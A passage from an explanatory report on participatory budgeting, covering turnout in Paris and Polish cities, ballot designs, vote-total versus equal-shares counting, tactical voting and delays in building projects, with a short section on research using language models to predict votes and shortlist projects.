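The number of voters can also rise even as many people drop out. Among the Paris voters the inspectors could track from 2016 to 2018, 76% voted in only one of the three years and 6% voted in all three. The city kept gaining new voters faster than it lost old ones, which it can't do indefinitely.

The inspectors don't know much about who votes or submits proposals. Most voters are women, while most people who submit proposals are men. Online voters are more likely than Parisians in general to be between 25 and 54. The city has collected no data on voters' occupations, although its council asked for it in 2018.

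The figures for poorer neighbourhoods are encouraging. In 2017, 4% of residents there voted, slightly below the city average of 4.4%. By 2019 the figure was 7%, above the average of 5.9%. In the 17th district, the city had increased the number of ballot boxes in such areas from one to three. The boxes in one part of the district collected paper votes equal to a fifth of the population of its poorer neighbourhoods. A city can therefore change how self-selected its voters are, but whoever decides where the boxes go also influences who votes.

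Since 2019, Warsaw has required a national identification number to vote. UODO, Poland's data protection authority, points out that this kind of rule excludes residents without one, such as some foreign nationals.

### Approving, ranking or filling a budget

Most cities that hold budget votes ask people to approve a few projects. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, compared this with five other kinds of ballot. They paid just over 1,800 people online to vote in an imaginary city with a budget of 500,000 and either 10 or 20 projects taken from real votes. Each person used one kind of ballot, chosen at random, and then answered questions about their vote, to check whether they had been paying attention.

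| Ballot | Time needed | Accuracy when recalling one's own vote |
|---|---|---|
| Approve up to five projects | Shortest | Middle |
| Fill a budget with projects | Short | Middle |
| Rank all projects | Short | High |
| Approve every project worth at least 10 points out of 100 | Long | Middle |
| Divide 100 points among projects | Long | Lowest |
| Rank all projects by value for money | Longest | High |

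On average, 58 of the roughly 75 people in each group passed the recall test. People who approved up to five projects also felt best able to express their preferences, although a full ranking contains more information. The differences in time were modest, however, and *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that only ranking by value for money took significantly longer than the rest.

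Real voters may behave differently from people paid to vote in an imaginary city. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, used data from a Stanford University platform that has hosted more than 150 votes, mostly for American local governments. Across 121 of these votes, ballots with more projects or more text took longer to complete, but people were no more likely to give up halfway. People abandoned ballots that asked them to fill a budget about four percentage points more often. This may be due to the cities that chose those ballots, since in a few small randomised tests fewer people gave up on filling a budget than on ranking projects. Filling a budget also took longer than approving projects in this data, but Fairstein and colleagues report that an earlier study, *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020), found that the two took about the same time.

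The kind of ballot changes what people choose. Someone who may approve four projects has no reason to care whether a playground costs $50,000 or $100,000, but someone filling a budget has to give up something else to get the expensive one. Gelauff and Goel compared the two kinds of ballot in 17 elections, using the same voters for both. In 13 elections, people chose significantly more expensive projects on average when approving projects than when filling a budget, and in two they chose cheaper ones.

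Voters who fill a budget on a paper ballot have to add up the costs themselves. Konstancin-Jeziorna lets residents pick any projects costing up to 1.2 million złoty in total, and a paper ballot that goes over the limit is void. The 21 projects that initially passed vetting cost nearly 1.3 million złoty together, so voters could pick almost all of them. Gelauff and Goel suggest that voters rank projects on paper and a computer then fills the budget in that order. The results are close, but not identical, to those of a ballot on which voters fill the budget themselves.

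Ordinary ballots produce errors too. Gość Niedzielny's *Wygrali wszyscy* reports that almost 167,000 people took part in Warsaw's first budget vote but cast only 148,814 valid votes, which means about one vote in nine didn't count.

### Lists too long to read in full

Kraków's 2025 ballot had 141 citywide projects and 596 district ones, and each voter could pick three of each, according to Krakowski Holding Komunalny's *51 mln zł w rękach mieszkańców* (2025). A voter who spent 30 seconds reading about each citywide project would need about 70 minutes.

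Few people are likely to spend that long, so the order of the list and the search tool probably matter. Marczewska-Rytko reports that Warsaw residents found it hard to locate particular projects on the voting site, and that some were surprised how long it took to study even one properly. Nobody seems to have measured how many votes a project gains from appearing near the top. Gelauff and Goel had data on each project's position but didn't test its effect. The evidence on order effects from American ballot propositions is mixed and comes from much shorter lists.

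A city could cheaply test whether a project's position on the list affects its votes by shuffling the list for each online voter. If a project gets votes from 6% of the people who see it among the first ten and 3% of everyone else, a fixed order would have given projects in the first ten twice as many votes as equally popular projects further down.

### Counting by vote total or by equal shares

Nearly all cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, and skip any they can no longer afford. This lets a majority that votes together take the whole budget.

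Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 100. The 60 voters in the north all approve two projects costing 50 each, and the 40 voters in the south all approve one costing 40. Funding the projects with the most votes gives the north the whole budget. The method of equal shares first divides the budget equally among the voters, so each has 1 to spend, and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

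| Project | Votes | Cost | By vote total | By equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First northern project | 60 | 50 | Funded | Funded |
| Second northern project | 60 | 50 | Funded | Not funded |
| Southern project | 40 | 40 | Not funded | Funded |
| Total spent | | | 100 | 90 |

The northern voters pay about 0.83 each for their first project, which leaves them with 10 in total, too little for their second. The southern voters pay 1 each for their project. When voters can afford several projects, the method first funds the one that costs its supporters least relative to the benefit they get. Researchers measure that benefit in different ways.

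The remaining 10 stays unspent here because no project on the list costs 10 or less. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes the rule that the Polish town of Wieliczka uses when the leftover money could still pay for a project. The computer repeats the count, each time giving every voter one more unit of imaginary money. It stops when no other project fits into the real budget. If a repeat goes over the budget, the previous result stands.

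Wieliczka used equal shares in 2023 for a vote called Green Million, and the Swiss town of Aarau used it for one called City Idea. In Aarau, the method funded 17 projects, ten more than counting by vote total would have, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024).

Popular but expensive projects can lose under equal shares. If 80 of the 100 voters approve a swimming pool costing 90, they have only 80 to spend, so under the basic method the pool fails. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* re-counted earlier real votes and found that equal shares is likely to drop some of the four most popular projects. Whether that is fair depends on whether one thinks 17 small projects that please nearly everyone are better than a few large ones that please most people.

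Cities can also protect small areas by dividing the money in advance. In a recent edition, Poznań reserved 20.4 of its 28 million złoty for district projects, according to the City of Poznań's *Załącznik nr 3 do „Raportu o stanie miasta Poznania za rok 2025”* (2026). This is easier to explain than equal shares, but it doesn't help minorities who are spread across the city, such as wheelchair users or chess players.

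Equal shares also gives more stable results when few people vote. Fairstein and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of voters from their experiment and recounted their votes. With equal shares, the winning projects rarely changed even when only a quarter to half of the voters were included, and they were nearly the same whichever type of ballot people used. Choosing projects by vote total gave much less stable results. However, people who skip real votes are not a random group. If pensioners stay at home, equal shares will fund the same projects each time and leave out what pensioners want.

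### Tactical votes, padded projects and school campaigns

Voters with only three picks have a reason not to waste one on a project that is sure to win or lose. Under equal shares, a northern voter who expects the first project to pass may instead be tempted to leave it off her ballot, so that her neighbours pay for it and she keeps her money for something else. If 11 of the 60 do this, the other 49 can't raise 50 and the project fails.

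Nobody seems to know how common such tactics are, and Gelauff and Goel leave the question to future research. In Paris, the share of online voters who backed just one project fell from 36% in 2016 to 20% in 2019, while the share who used all their votes rose from 33% to 61%. People recruited by a project's supporters would probably vote for that project alone, but some single-project voters may have liked only one.

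Proposers can also exploit the counting rule. Suppose 50 of the 100 voters support a project costing 20, and its proposer adds extras until it costs 60. If voters only approve projects and the city ranks them by total votes, the project may not lose any votes. Under equal shares, the cost per supporter rises from 0.40 to 1.20, which is more than any voter's share, so the project fails.

Equal shares instead rewards splitting. If 80 voters want to renovate three playgrounds for 90 in total, a single proposal fails, but three separate proposals costing 30 each would get two of the playgrounds renovated. Cities can limit both tricks with price caps and separate funds. Poznań, for example, has one fund for small citywide projects and another for large ones. There seem to be no reliable figures on how often people pad or split projects, and merging makes such figures hard to collect. In Paris,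 the inspectors couldn't tell from the city's database which ballot projects came from several proposals.

Schools, libraries and clubs can bring in many votes at once. In Tarnów, in southern Poland, the public library's request for new books and e-books came first with 974 votes, according to Radio Kraków's *Tarnów mieszkańcy wybrali projekty budżetu obywatelskiego najwięcej głosów dla biblioteki*. The next three projects got 950, 943 and 926. A school that persuaded 100 more families to vote for the fourth project could have moved it to first place. A councillor wants the city to pay for regular winners like the library from its ordinary budget, to make room for other ideas. Without that change, a city can stop paying for library books and rely on residents to vote for them.

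Children's votes also make turnout look higher. The City of Paris' *Budget participatif parisien 2016* (2016) reported 158,964 voters, but only about 93,000 took part in the main vote. The other 66,000 or so, over 40% of the total, voted separately in schools. Because schools had their own €10 million, these votes inflated the turnout figure without affecting the main result. The Polish city of Piotrków Trybunalski similarly puts school and kindergarten projects in their own categories.

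Warsaw lets children vote in the main ballot, and those under 13 need a parent's consent. According to Pabulib, an online library of participatory budgeting results, the recorded ages in the city's June 2025 vote start at zero, so some parents probably voted on behalf of their babies. Two parents with three children could then cast five votes. Publishing the winners with and without young children's votes would show whether those votes changed the result.

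### From winning to being built

A winning project can take a long time to build. By mid-2026, Kraków's road authority had strengthened one road's verges with gravel and repaired part of a pavement, according to its quarterly project list (Zarząd Dróg Miasta Krakowa, *Stan realizacji zadań w ramach Budżetu Obywatelskiego Miasta Krakowa*, 2026). But a park path and two schemes to replace concrete were still being designed, with plans due in October or November, about a year after the vote.

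Cities tend to advertise the total number of projects they have completed. Warsaw carried out 4,000 ideas in nine years for half a billion złoty, according to TVP Info's *Głosowanie nad projektami zgłoszonymi w budżecie obywatelskim*, and the City of Paris (2024) counts more than 3,400 projects in ten years. Neither total shows what share of the winning projects was built, and the Paris total may include school projects or count several works from one winning project separately. In its central districts, the City of Paris (2025) reports completing more than 80 of 130 winning projects, or a little over 60%, and divides the completed ones into 474 "operations". Some of the unfinished projects had won only recently.

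Delays may be one reason people stop voting. Romańczyk surveyed 210 officials who work on public participation in Poland's six largest cities. More than 60% of those in Warsaw and Łódź called delays a serious barrier to participation, as did more than 40% in the other four. These are officials' opinions, and a better test would be whether people whose project was late are less likely to vote again. Researchers could use a list like Kraków's to work out how late each project is.

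### Tests of AI

Researchers have started testing whether language models could take over parts of the process. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 predict how many votes each project would get in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. The models received each project's name, cost and district, and some information about an earlier vote. A city could use such predictions to cut a list of 700 projects to one short enough that people might read it.

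Some of the Wrocław votes date from 2017, so the models may have seen the results in training. A bigger problem is that mistakes in a shortlist can go unnoticed. If the AI wrongly predicts that nobody wants a skate park, voters never get the chance to choose it. To catch such errors, officials could add ten randomly chosen rejected projects to the ballot every year. If any of them won, officials would know that the shortlist was leaving out projects people want.

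*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) tests whether models can infer what people want and divide the budget themselves. This would be especially risky with equal shares, because that method depends on knowing which individuals support which projects, and AI proxies have so far been better at predicting groups than individuals. In *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026), the models design the counting rule. An AI might well find a rule that performs better in simulations, but a city would have to explain it to the people whose projects lost. Fairstein and colleagues consider simplicity the main remaining argument for vote totals, and a rule invented by an AI could be harder to explain than equal shares.

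### From playgrounds to policies

Kraków's ballot shows that a city can put over 700 items to the public at once, at least when each person needs to care about only a few of them. If most residents ignore a proposed bench, the few who want it can decide with little harm. It is riskier for most residents to ignore a proposed change to tenancy law, because the change will apply to everyone.

These ballots also have no way to vote against a project. If 3,000 people approve a new road and 10,000 oppose it, the road can still win. This rarely matters for playgrounds, which few people oppose, but most policies have opponents. A ballot on policies would need a "no" option, and the research on ballots where people approve projects, rank them or fill a budget doesn't show how people would use one.

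Counting rules are even harder to transfer. A fixed budget keeps the total affordable, and equal shares works because every project has a price. A speed limit or a ban on smoking in parks may cost the government almost nothing but greatly affect people's lives. If equal shares counted only that cost, a few supporters could pass almost any cheap ban. Somebody would have to set a price that included the burden on everyone else, which would give them great power over which policies passed.

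The turnout figures probably apply better to consultations on thousands of decisions. Participatory budgeting offers people something concrete, often on their own street, and usually takes a few minutes once a year. Even so, around 90% or more of residents in Paris, Warsaw, Kraków and New York didn't vote in the years described here. A government that put thousands of less tangible policies to an open vote could hardly expect higher turnout.
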